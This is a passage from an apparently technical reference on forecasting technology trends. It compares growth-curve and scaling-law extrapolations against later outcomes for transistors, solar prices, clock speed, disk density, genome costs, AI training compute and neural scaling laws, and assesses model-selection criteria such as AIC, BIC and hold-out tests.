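*Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), an earlier test on real data by the same two researchers, fitted 17 models to 25 series on telephone ownership in 15 countries. Each fit used 20 years of data, and the test covered the next 10 or 11 years, which were withheld from the fit. The simple logistic curve, a local version of it and the Gompertz curve (an asymmetric S-shape) forecast significantly better than more elaborate models such as the extended logistic. This is direct evidence for simple curves when the forecast reaches about half as far ahead as the fitted data reach back.

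Meade and Islam's *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001) reviews the wider literature and likewise concludes that simpler models tend to forecast better, though no single model is best for every process. It also concludes that short-term forecasts are a good indicator of whether a diffusion model is appropriate. That is plausible when growth is already slowing, because the candidate curves soon separate, unlike the exponential and superexponential in the invented series.

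Models with more structure sometimes forecast more accurately. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes one comparison in which a Lotka–Volterra model, which represents interactions between technologies, outperformed logistic curves and Moore's law.

### Progress in steps

Performance records often stay flat for years and then jump. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, built a model called Step And Wait around this pattern. It separately predicts the size of the next jump and the time until it happens, basing both predictions on the technology's own history and the typical behaviour of other technologies.

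They collected 804 yearly observations on 25 technologies, including lamps, printers, displays and car batteries. They withheld the last five years of each series and fitted the models to the logarithm of performance in the earlier years. The table shows the median errors. The last column covers versions of the models that also used explanatory variables, such as the number of competing technologies.

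| Model | Past performance only | With explanatory variables |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Without explanatory variables, predicting no change was more accurate than the exponential and both S-shaped curves. An information criterion would probably not have favored that prediction, because most of these technologies had improved a great deal over their full histories, and a flat line fitted to all the past data would have scored much worse than a rising one. The exponential's forecasts also started from the last observation, so its errors came from projecting too much growth, not from a poor starting point.

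Step And Wait has many more parameters than an exponential, but it estimates most of them from many series together, like the machine-learning models in M5. Pooling also generally gave the other models better forecasts than fitting each technology separately.

The test used only one five-year holdout period per technology, and Step And Wait was best or tied for best on just 10 of the 25 technologies. A short test favors a no-change forecast because many technologies won't have jumped yet.

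### Technologies missing from the data

All these studies are limited to technologies with usable records. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production, in a unit whose meaning didn't change. That ruled out products that failed early or changed too much to compare over time. Much of the data came from published experience curves, and researchers have little reason to publish a curve for a technology that didn't improve. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample may not represent technologies in general.

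Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity (whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data). They tested for improvement using each full series, including the years that the hindcasts later treated as unknown, so a forecaster working at the time could not have applied the same filter. The reported errors therefore describe technologies that kept improving overall, and probably understate the errors to expect for a technology that merely looks promising today.

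The longest forecasts also come from very few technologies. A forecast 20 years ahead, fitted on five yearly changes, needs a series of at least 26 years, and only nine of the 53 are that long. Those nine produce 121 forecasts at that distance, 54 of them for the price of American milk. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall results much, but it doesn't add any technologies at the longest distances. Many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, so the hindcasts don't cover later prices for those chemicals.

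However, Farmer and Lafond expect that cleaner data would give more accurate forecasts. Products such as televisions improved in quality while their prices fell, and some series record prices instead of costs.

The selection of technologies probably makes every rule that extrapolates past improvement look more accurate than it is, especially rules that assume no slowdown. For the 13 excluded technologies, a forecast of no change might well have been more accurate than Moore's law. The hindcasts are therefore stronger evidence for using few parameters than for expecting exponential improvement to continue. The same caution applies to AI, since forecasters chose to study it after it had improved quickly.

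## Technology trends that held, slowed or sped up

The next table compares log-linear forecasts with outcomes for six well-known trends, because averages over dozens of technologies do not show how large the error becomes when one trend breaks.

| Trend | Fitted period | Log-linear fit | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a processor | 1971–1993 | Doubles every 2.1 years | 30 billion in 2021 | 57 billion | 0.5 |
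| Solar module price per watt | 1976–2010 | Falls 11% a year | $0.70 in 2019 | $0.38 | 1.8 |
| Processor clock speed | 1987–2001 | Doubles every 2 years | 300 GHz in 2016 | About 4 GHz | 75 |
| Hard-disk density per square inch | 1956–2005 | Grows 44% a year | 33 terabits in 2021 | 1.1 terabits | 30 |
| Cost of sequencing a genome | 2001–2007 | Falls 34% a year | $15,300 in 2022 | About $500 | 30 |
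| Compute of the largest AI training run | 2012–2017 | Doubles every 3.4 months | 3 × 10³¹ operations in 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 55,000 |

The genome line is a least-squares fit to every data point in its period. The other lines join the first and last values or use a published growth rate, so their errors are approximate.

### Transistors and solar modules

In 1965 Gordon Moore had about six years of data, over which the number of components on a chip had doubled every year. He forecast 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years, and people now call this slower trend Moore's law. The original line, extended to 2021, gives about 5 × 10¹⁸ components, roughly 80 million times too many. The few data points he had in 1965 all lay near the original line and gave no statistical sign that the trend would slow.

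The slower exponential trend in transistor counts has held. Intel's 4004 processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium had 3.1 million in 1993. An exponential curve through those two points gives 30 billion for 2021, about half the 57 billion in that year's Apple M1 Max. A penalty that favored the plain exponential in 1993 would have helped the forecaster.

Manufacturers helped sustain the trend by planning for it. Their shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, specified how small each coming generation's features had to be, so that suppliers could prepare. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) lists "requirement" against "prediction" among the roadmap's tensions. A forecaster could have learned about this coordination from the industry but not from the curve. Coordination was not enough by itself, however, because the roadmap also covered clock speed,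 whose growth still slowed.

Solar module prices fell from about $106 per watt in 1976 to about $2 in 2010, in constant dollars. Continuing at the same average rate of decline would have brought the price to $0.70 in 2019, but the actual price was $0.38. The random-walk model uses yearly shocks of about 0.15 in log price for solar modules, so this miss is about 1.2 standard deviations, well within the expected range.

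Prices fell very unevenly between those endpoints. They stalled for several years in the mid-2000s while purified silicon was scarce, then fell steeply once producers had built new plants. A hold-out test at the end of the stall would probably have favored a curve that levelled off, but anyone who knew the reason for the stall could have expected it to be temporary.

### Clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes per second. Intel's chips went from 20 MHz in 1987 to 2 GHz in 2001, and Rusu (2001), in slides for the company, described the trend as a doubling with each generation of manufacturing technology. Kahng puts the historical rate at a doubling every two years. At that rate, clock speeds would have risen from the roadmap's 1.7 GHz for 2001 to 38 GHz in 2010 and about 300 GHz in 2016. Intel reached 3.8 GHz in late 2004, but its desktop processors still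 ran at about 4 GHz in 2016.

In 2001, selection rules would not have indicated the coming slowdown. The doubling time had shortened from about 3.5 years in 1987–1993 to about 1.5 years in 1997–2001. If AIC, BIC or a hold-out test had selected anything other than the straight line, it would probably have been a superexponential, which would have been even less accurate.

The heat limit follows from a short calculation. The power that a chip uses per unit of area is roughly proportional to

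N × C × V² × f

where N is the number of transistors in that area, C the electrical capacitance of each, V the voltage and f the clock speed. When engineers shrink every length to 0.7 of its former value, N doubles, C falls to 0.7 and the transistors can switch 1.4 times as fast. If the voltage also falls to 0.7, the product is 2 × 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4 = 0.96, so the chip gets faster without getting hotter. This is Dennard scaling, named after Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues in 1974.

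Voltage could not keep falling to 0.7 times its previous value each generation, because lower voltages require transistors that switch on more easily, and these leak much more current when they are off. Kahng's slides put the factor at 0.85 instead, which makes power per unit of area grow 1.4 times per generation, or about twofold if designers also double the clock speed.

About half of each doubling in clock speed came from faster transistors, and the rest from dividing the work into shorter steps, with fewer logic operations per cycle. Kahng put the practical minimum for a cycle at 14 to 16 times the delay of a standard logic gate, and concluded in June 2002 that clock speed could not keep doubling each generation. Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues had already warned in *Clock Rate versus IPC* in 2000 of diminishing gains in clock rates and of wires that did not improve as chips shrank.

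Knowing the causes improved the forecast a good deal but didn't make it accurate. The 2001 roadmap allowed for slower growth and forecast 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. The 2016 figure was too high by a factor of 7, compared with 75 for the historical line. Pat Gelsinger of Intel similarly predicted in 2001 that chips would reach 10 to 30 GHz within ten years, and said that by then they would produce as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor if nothing changed (quoted in Kapoor, 2011, *Power is Getting Even More Difficult to Manage*). By 2006, Naffziger wrote in slides on processor design that "scaling doesn't bail us out any more" (Naffziger, 2006).

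Transistor counts kept rising because designers could use the extra transistors to add processor cores, without a faster clock. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) projected that the number of cores would double with each generation. Only clock speed depended on falling voltage, though the two trends had looked like parts of the same progress.

### Hard-disk density

Scientific American's *Kryder's Law*, published in 2005, reported that disk density had grown from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to 100 billion. That is 44% a year, and at that rate disks would have held 33 terabits per square inch in 2021. According to Tom's Hardware, density had been about 1.1 terabits per square inch for several years. Manufacturers doubled drive capacity between 2016 and 2021 with only a small increase in density.

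People based long-range plans on the old trend. The Register (2014) recounts that they usually assumed anyone who could afford to store data for a few years could afford to store it forever, because the later cost would be negligible.

Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in* describes about 20 years of density growth at around 25% a year, then a period at 60% after the introduction of a more sensitive read head. A forecaster applying a simplicity penalty in 2005 could easily have selected a model with a breakpoint and extrapolated the faster recent slope. The 2001 chip roadmap also used 60% a year for storage density. From 2005 to 2021, that rate gives 184 terabits per square inch, about 170 times too high, compared with 30 times for the plain line.

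The Step And Wait model, which was built for uneven progress, did not help either. In a study of the economics of long-term storage, Rosenthal (2013) compared it with Kryder's law on disk data from 1971 to 2009. The two gave similar growth rates, 0.31 and 0.28, and the data ended just before the slowdown became visible. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn) reports that by 2017 the eight-year average growth rate had fallen to 14% a year and growth was still slowing.

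The physical limit comes from heat. A disk stores each bit in a cluster of magnetic grains, and engineers fit in more bits by making the grains smaller. If a grain is too small, random thermal motion can reverse its magnetization and erase data. The typical time until that happens is about

10⁻⁹ × exp(KV/kT) seconds

where V is the grain's volume, K measures how strongly the material holds its magnetization, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. When KV/kT is 60, the time is 3.6 billion years. Halving the volume reduces it to three hours.

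Materials with a larger K resist heat better, but a write head of ordinary size cannot produce a strong enough field to magnetize them. One remedy is to heat the spot briefly with a laser during writing. Rosenthal (2020) observed that this technology and a rival using microwaves had still not reached the volume market after years of seeming imminent.

Physicists understood the limit on hard disk density well before the slowdown but had trouble predicting when disks would reach it. Analyses from the late 1990s put the limit for the recording method then in use at around 40 gigabits per square inch. Manufacturers switched to perpendicular recording, which magnetizes the disk at right angles to its surface, and eventually passed 1,000 gigabits per square inch.

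### The cost of a genome

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked how much its sequencing centers spend to sequence a human-sized genome. The 21 entries in its published table up to October 2007 are all for machines based on the method Frederick Sanger developed in the 1970s. The cost fell from $95.3 million in September 2001 to $7.1 million in October 2007.

With t in years since September 2001, least squares gives

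line: ln(cost in $ millions) = 4.399 − 0.415t

quadratic: ln(cost in $ millions) = 4.635 − 0.630t + 0.0340t²

The squared term is positive, so the quadratic describes a slowing decline. The cost did fall more slowly over time. It halved in six months, from $40.2 million in October 2003 to $20.4 million in April 2004, and then took three and a half years to fall by another factor of 2.9.

A hold-out test fits the same two curves to the 13 entries up to October 2005 and scores them on the next eight quarters. The table gives the typical error on those quarters as a ratio, along with the criteria and forecasts from fits to all 21 entries.

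| | Line | Quadratic | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | −75.3 | −88.2 | – |
| AICc | −73.9 | −85.7 | – |
| BIC | −72.2 | −84.0 | – |
| Typical hold-out error, 2006–2007 | Factor of 1.43 | Factor of 1.21 | – |
| Cost in October 2015 | $236,000 | $12.2 million | $1,245 |
| Cost in May 2022 | $15,300 | $456 million | About $500 |

All three criteria favor the quadratic by about 12 points or more, a large margin, and the hold-out test also favors it. But the quadratic's forecast for 2015 is too high by a factor of almost 10,000, while the line's is too high by a factor of 190. The quadratic predicts that the cost would reach a minimum of $5.6 million around the end of 2010 and then rise, which no forecaster would have believed. But a forecaster who took the quadratic as evidence of a slowdown, and assumed the cost would level off at a few million dollars, would still have done much worse than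 one who used the line.

The squared term removes 51% of the squared error. It would remove just over a third on average from a random walk with no curvature, so part of the large margin may be spurious. Treating the series as a random walk still gives a poor forecast. That model predicts about $237,000 for October 2015, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 2.3, and the actual figure was more than six standard deviations away.

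A change of method broke the trend. Sanger machines read a limited number of DNA fragments at a time in thin tubes, while the newer machines read millions in parallel on a surface. The centers changed over in January 2008, and the cost fell to about $3 million that quarter and below $100,000 by October 2009. From 2008 the figures also measure something different: re-sequencing, which uses an existing human genome as a guide. They are based on reading each stretch 30 times for the most common short-read method, instead of the earlier 6.

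Public records could have revealed new sequencing machines that no analysis of the 21 costs could detect, because the machines had not yet contributed to those costs. analytica-world's *NHGRI Expands Effort to Revolutionize Sequencing Technologies* reports that most recipients of the institute's first technology grants, in October 2004, were working towards a $100,000 genome, and that later grants aimed at $1,000. The 2007 line does not reach $100,000 until late 2017. In August 2007, NHGRI (2007) announced another $15 million for new sequencing methods, and one second-generation machine had been on sale since 2005. A forecaster who knew this had good reason to expect a break, but could not have known which method would succeed or how far the cost would fall.

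Adopting the new slope after the break would have caused the opposite error. From January 2008 to October 2011, the cost fell by about 80% a year, to $7,743. Extending that line to October 2015 gives $13, which is 95 times too low, because progress slowed once the new machines were established. Front Line Genomics reports that Illumina, the leading manufacturer, claimed a price as low as $200 in 2024, though that price may leave out some costs the institute counts. The line from before the break gives about $6,200 for that year.

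### Compute for training AI

In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, used 300,000 times as much compute in 2017 as AlexNet, the image classifier at the start of the series. OpenAI warned against being confident that the trend would stop soon, but also wrote that past trends could not show how long it would last.

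The compute trend stopped almost immediately. *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) reports less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Growth later resumed at a slower rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

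The difference between doubling times of 3.4 and 5.2 months compounds quickly. Extended from AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 × 10²³ operations, the 2018 line gives about 3 × 10³¹ for July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. The pause after 2017 also accounts for part of this gap.

A test in 2018 would probably have supported the line or something steeper. Training compute for the largest models of 2015–2017 had been doubling about every three months, faster than for other models. Two of them, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, used far more compute than the other systems and came at the end of the series, where points most affect the slope.

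BIC did favor the break later. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* compared a single exponential with exponentials that change slope or jump, and with hyperbolic growth. For models that ranked in the top ten by compute when released, an exponential that changed slope in January 2018 beat the single exponential by 38 BIC points, or by 21 without the two AlphaGo models. Ten-fold cross-validation, which leaves out a tenth of the data at a time, also favored the break.

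The forecast depended on the choice of data as much as on the penalty. Growth after the break was 3.3 times a year with the AlphaGo models and 4.2 times without them, while the single exponential grew 5.3 times a year in both cases. When Epoch AI analysed all notable models instead of the top ten, the single exponential scored better on BIC by 6 points. For Google DeepMind's largest models, a curve with a jump scored better on BIC by 34 points, but the plain exponential did better in cross-validation, and Epoch AI kept the simpler curve.

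Starting from Gemini Ultra, which used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, these slopes of 3.3, 4.2 and 5.3 times a year give about 3.4, 4.8 and 6.9 × 10²⁶ operations for July 2025. The middle figure is closest to the estimated compute of Grok 4. This test hardly separates the three slopes because it relies on a single model whose compute is uncertain, but after five years the fastest and slowest forecasts would differ by a factor of about 10.

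### Causes as a guide to breaks

In the histories of clock speed, disk density and genome costs, the straight line forecast better than the more flexible curves that recent data favored. Clock speed and disk density had recently grown unusually fast, so extra curvature or a breakpoint would have raised forecasts that were already too high. Genome costs had been falling more slowly just before they collapsed. This is evidence for using few parameters, but not for relying on the penalties to choose them, since AIC, AICc and BIC all accept the squared term in the genome data. The evidence is also limited because the six histories are famous cases, not a random sample.

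Engineers were better at identifying what would give way than at predicting when, and they also raised false alarms. The 2001 chip roadmap marked many requirements as "red bricks", meaning that nobody yet knew how to meet them, and Kahng expected increasing difficulty with conventional transistors from about 2007. Chipmakers got past those obstacles with new insulating materials and transistor shapes, both of which Kahng's slides list as possible solutions. A forecaster who had treated every red brick as the end of the trend would have been wrong about transistor counts but right about clock speed.

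The most useful early warning about the AI compute trend came from estimating when budgets would run out. Carey (2018) estimated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that pace, a private company would be spending $20 billion on an experiment in about four years, and even the US government would reach $200 billion, about 1% of GDP, in five or six. Allowing for much cheaper specialized chips, Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most. This upper limit was correct, but the trend ended well before any budget ran out.

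The same reasoning applies to today's slower trend. Epoch AI reports that training costs are rising 3.5 times a year and that chip performance per dollar is improving 1.49 times a year. Their product, 5.2, is close to the measured growth in compute. Suppose the largest run now costs $1 billion and spending stops growing at Carey's $200 billion. Spending would reach that limit in a little over four years, after which compute would grow only about 1.5 times a year unless developers trained for longer. Ten years from now, the largest run would use roughly a thousandth of the compute that the log-linear fit predicts. Epoch AI expects the current trends to continue through 2030, so the data may not show this slowdown for years.

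## Neural scaling laws tested on larger models

A laboratory can check a forecast of how performance changes with compute, data or model size by training a bigger model instead of waiting years. Researchers have therefore tested selection rules on points beyond the fitted data, although many of the tests extend to only a few times the largest fitted scale.

### The candidate curves

In the table, L is the loss or error rate and x is a single resource. The last two formulas use both the number of model parameters, N, and the amount of training data, D. The final column shows how many adjustable numbers each formula has.

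| Curve | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | L = a x^(−b) | 2 |
| Power law with a floor | L = c + a x^(−b) | 3 |
| Shifted power law | L = a (1/x + d)^b | 3 |
| Power law with a floor and a ceiling | (L − c)/(h − L)^g = a x^(−b) | 5 |
| Broken power law, one break | L = c + a x^(−b) [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−gf) | 6 |
| Kaplan form | L = [(N₀/N)^(p/q) + D₀/D]^q | 4 |
| Chinchilla form | L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β | 5 |

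The floor, c or E, is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, for example because no model can predict text perfectly. The ceiling, h, is the score from random guessing. With its floor subtracted, the broken power law is two straight lines on log axes, joined by a bend. The slope is −b before the break at d and −(b + g) after it, and f sets how gradual the bend is. Each further break adds three parameters.

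Leaving out the floor, the loss that no model can get below, may barely affect predictions near the data but cause large errors far beyond it. In an invented example, the loss is 1.7 + 2.3x^(−0.15), measured at x = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. A pure power law fitted to the logarithms stays within 1.5% of all four points. At x = 10 million, 10,000 times the largest measured value, it predicts a loss of 1.34, which is below the floor of 1.7 and well below the true value of 1.91.

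### Two rules for model size

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted power laws to language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models in 2022, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and put the exponent at about 0.5. With a thousand times more compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model 155 times larger and 6.5 times more training data, while Hoffmann's rule increases both about 32 times.

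DeepMind tested its rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (word fragments), or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla did better on most evaluations than the company's earlier Gopher, which used about as much compute but had four times as many parameters and much less training data.

Later reanalyses traced the disagreement mainly to how the experiments were run and measured. Pearce and Song showed in 2024 that Kaplan's team had left some parameters out of its count, which distorts the exponent when models are small. Porian and colleagues, also in 2024, attributed the disagreement to uncounted compute in the model's last layer, a warm-up phase too long for small models, and training settings not adjusted for model size. After correcting these, they got an exponent close to Hoffmann's. A simplicity penalty would not have revealed any of these problems,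 because its calculation assumes the measurements are correct.

How researchers estimate the parameters can also change a forecast. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered Hoffmann's data points from a published chart and refitted the Chinchilla form. The original parameters fitted those points poorly, and the original confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. The old and new fits give similar losses for Chinchilla (1.94 and 1.97) but different loss floors (1.69 and 1.82). Both fits have five parameters, so AIC and BIC penalize them equally.

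### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes the best-known successful forecast from a scaling law. The company fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

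This is good evidence that a three-parameter curve can extrapolate accurately over a long distance when a laboratory trains every model by the same method. But it is only one forecast, and OpenAI could choose which forecasts to publish. OpenAI also did not report how the other candidates in the table would have done.

### Choosing a curve by its extrapolation error

In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022), Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai argued that researchers should judge scaling laws by how well they extrapolate rather than how well they fit. A power law with a floor, for example, always fits at least as well as a pure one, and the best-fitting parameters need not extrapolate best. They proposed fitting each law to the smaller runs and scoring its predictions on the larger ones. They also released a benchmark of learning curves and introduced the form with a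 floor and a ceiling.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) tested the broken power law on this benchmark. The broken power law extrapolated best on 50 of the 72 image-classification curves and 15 of the 20 language curves. The form with a floor and a ceiling was second on images, where it was best on 10 curves. The pure power law was best on two curves in each group.

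On many of the image curves, adding a floor parameter to the pure power law did not change its error, presumably because the best-fitting floor was zero. The broken law was riskier. On one curve for the Caltech101 image set, its typical error was 19%, compared with 8% for the pure power law.

To choose the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues suggest holding out the largest few of the points available for fitting and keeping the number that predicts them best. This works like expanding-window validation, but with the points ordered by scale instead of time. They did not use an information criterion to choose the number of breaks. The broken law's wins are therefore evidence for flexible curves whose complexity is chosen by how well they extrapolate, rather than by how well they fit.

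### A second team's results

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the same five forms on more curves in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. The table gives the average error in the logarithm of the loss or error rate, so 0.05 means a typical miss of about 5%. The third column covers curves from many language models. The fourth covers double descent, in which error falls, rises and then falls again as the resource grows.

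| Method | 72 image curves | 44 language curves | 192 language-model curves | 16 double-descent curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | 0.105 | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.114 |
| With a floor | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.114 |
| Shifted | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.133 |
| Floor and ceiling | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| Broken | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.047 |
| Prior-fitted network | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.034 |

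On the image curves, each more flexible law had a lower error than the one before it, or about the same. On the 192 language-model curves, the broken law did worse than every other law, including the pure power law.

The rerun also weakens the 2022 result. On the 72 image curves, the broken law's average error was 0.032 in the published results and 0.041 in the rerun. The form with a floor and a ceiling averaged 0.042 in both, so the broken law's lead almost disappears. On ten curves from BIG-Bench, a collection of language tasks, the broken law's error rose from 0.007 to 0.016, which put it last of the five.

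The formula was the same both times, so the difference probably comes from the fitting. A search over six or more parameters can settle on a poor solution, and the analyst must also choose how many breaks to allow. The 2022 paper also describes dropping early points before a sharp break, again using held-out points to choose where to cut. A parameter count doesn't measure how much skill it takes to fit a curve.

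The prior-fitted network had the lowest average error in all four groups. Lee and colleagues trained this neural network on 1.6 million artificial curves to predict the rest of a new curve from its start, with a range of uncertainty. They built the artificial curves from shifted and floor-and-ceiling power laws, adding random breaks and some rising stretches. Like the machine-learning winners of the forecasting competitions, the network learns its many parameters from other curves.

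Simplicity still had some value in the design of the artificial curves. When Lee and colleagues trained the network on artificial curves without breaks or rising stretches, its error on the language curves was 0.015, compared with 0.019 for the full version. They attribute this to the language curves being too simple to need the extra shapes. On double descent, the simpler training about doubled the error, from 0.034 to 0.071.

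### Who chose the tests

The inventors of a flexible curve may pick data that favor it. This concern has limited force against the main 2022 comparison, which used a benchmark released by the inventors of a rival form, but it applies more to the paper's additional examples. In one set, Caballero and colleagues fitted their curve to results from seven sizes of GPT-3 and predicted the eighth, which is 13 times larger. They say they show tasks where the results varied little between training runs, and that many other tasks would need considerably more than seven points.

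AICc could not have selected the broken law used for those forecasts, however well it fitted. The law has six parameters, so with seven data points the denominator in AICc's correction is zero and the penalty is infinite.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken law to several resources at once, such as model size, data and training steps. Its formula extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. The objection is stronger here because the authors assembled the tasks themselves and most of the rivals were cut-down versions of their own formula. The outside rivals for images were the Chinchilla form and a variant for repeated data, both designed for the loss of language models. The variant was off by a factor of two or more on some image tasks.

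The most informative comparison uses losses from Hoffmann's own training runs, which should suit the Chinchilla form best. That form missed the held-out losses by 1.7%, while the unified law missed them by 0.4%. One simplified version of the unified law also missed by 0.4%, so most of the improvement didn't require the full formula.

With enough breaks, each cut-down version can approximate any smooth surface that the unified law can, so Caballero and colleagues attribute the cut-down versions' weaker forecasts to their structure. For example, the unified law requires performance to approach a limit that depends only on model size as data grows without bound. Such a constraint can improve a forecast without reducing the number of parameters, so a simplicity penalty does not account for it.

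The extrapolation distances are less impressive than the win rates. The three papers' result tables report errors, but not how far each held-out point lies beyond the fitted data. The 2022 paper has separate examples that extrapolate more than tenfold, including one group that extrapolates more than 100,000-fold. The 2026 paper extrapolates tenfold in two resources at once, on a small artificial task.

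### AICc on seven dataset sizes

Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, trained neural networks on 2,500 to 160,000 materials to predict how metals respond to light, and used AICc to choose the scaling curve. For loss as a function of dataset size, a broken power law had a better AICc than a plain one in all three networks. The loss fell with an exponent of 0.15 to 0.18 up to a break somewhere between 27,000 and 52,000 materials, and with an exponent of about 0.4 after it.

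The evidence for a bend is strong. The AICc values imply that the broken law reduced the squared error by 91% to 98%. The choice between two versions of the broken law was much closer. One version has a free scale, an extra parameter that multiplies the whole curve. The next table gives one network's AICc values and the AIC and BIC values calculated from them.

| Curve | Parameters | AIC | BIC | AICc |
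|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2 | −39.2 | −39.3 | −36.2 |
| Power law with a floor | 3 | −37.2 | −37.4 | −29.2 |
| Broken, fixed scale | 3 | −65.7 | −65.9 | −57.7 |
| Broken, free scale | 4 | −69.9 | −70.1 | −49.9 |

AIC and BIC would have chosen the four-parameter curve for all three networks. With seven data points, the fourth parameter raises the penalty by 2 under AIC, 1.9 under BIC and 14 under AICc.

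The values also show that the authors left the noise variance out of the parameter count, the mistake described in the first section of this reference. Counting it reduces the broken law's lead over the plain power law by 7 points for each network. The leads of 21.5, 17.8 and 10.0 become 14.5, 10.8 and 3.0, so the broken law still wins, but only narrowly for one network. (The AIC formula printed in the paper would reward larger errors, but the tabulated values are consistent with the standard one.)

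Großmann and colleagues did not test their curves on larger datasets, so nobody knows whether AICc chose the better forecast. The choice matters even at 1.6 million materials, only ten times the largest set. At that size, the broken law for the network in the table predicts a loss of 0.24, while a single power law fitted to the same stretch of that curve predicts about 0.39.

AICc could not have been used to detect the bend from only the four smallest sizes, up to 20,000 materials, because its correction for a three-parameter curve is infinite with four data points. A power law through the first three points of the fitted curve predicts a loss of about 0.75 at 160,000 materials, where the fitted curve gives 0.58.

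The paper departs from AICc's ranking once, in its fits for model size. A broken law had the better AICc for one network, by 1.4 points, but the paper uses a power law with a floor so that all three networks have the same form. Both curves have three parameters. The power law with a floor implies that making models larger eventually stops helping, whereas under a broken law performance can keep improving slowly.

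### AICc and BIC beside hold-out tests

Everett and Qiu (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, compared BIC and AIC with extrapolation tests on the same data. They studied four optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Their 76 losses came from models with 51, 124 and 253 million parameters. The shortest runs used Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, and the longest used 256 times as many.

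The seven candidate formulas had 17 to 21 parameters, because most parameters differed between optimizers. Two of them, including the Chinchilla form, fitted poorly. Their typical errors were above 0.014, compared with about 0.003 for the other five, and their AICc and BIC scores were worse by about 200 points or more. Fit alone was enough reason to reject them, and the authors did so before running the hold-out tests, so the tests can't show whether those two would also have forecast worse.

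One of the rejected formulas shows what parameter counts miss. With p for model size and t for training tokens, both suitably scaled, its loss for each optimizer is

L = E + A p^(−α) + C p^(−γ) t^(−δ)

with γ and δ positive. A much better candidate replaces the last term with C p^(−u) (t/p)^(−δ), which is the same expression with γ = u − δ. The only difference is that γ may now be negative, so that a larger model can need more data before it reaches its potential. Both formulas have 21 parameters, yet their AICc scores differ by 237 points.

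The five remaining candidates come from two families. The additive family uses the formula just described, without the restriction on γ. The coupled family uses

L = E + [A p^(−m/k) + B t^(−β)]^k

which becomes the Chinchilla form when k = 1. The table gives the criteria and two of the hold-out tests, with errors in thousandths of a unit of loss. In the first test, the authors left out the two longest runs at each model size in turn. In the second, they left out the largest model completely.

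| Formula | Parameters | AICc | BIC | Error, two longest runs | Error, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, shared size exponent | 18 | −821.8 | −791.9 | 6.0 | 30.6 |
| Additive, separate size exponents | 21 | −818.2 | −786.4 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Coupled, shared m | 18 | −822.8 | −792.8 | 5.5 | 90.7 |
| Coupled, shared m/k | 18 | −821.0 | −791.0 | 5.6 | 87.0 |
| Coupled, separate m | 21 | −819.9 | −788.1 | 5.5 | 86.8 |

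The coupled formula with a shared m was best by both AICc and BIC, and the authors used it for their main results. It predicted longer training runs about as well as any other formula. But its error for the largest model was the highest of the five formulas, and 20 times that of the additive formula with separate exponents, which ranked last by both criteria. Weighting the forecasts by AICc would not have helped much, because the additive formula would have received only 4% of the weight.

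The number of parameters doesn't explain the failure either. Of the two formulas with 21 parameters, one predicted the largest model well and the other did almost as badly as the formula selected using the criteria.

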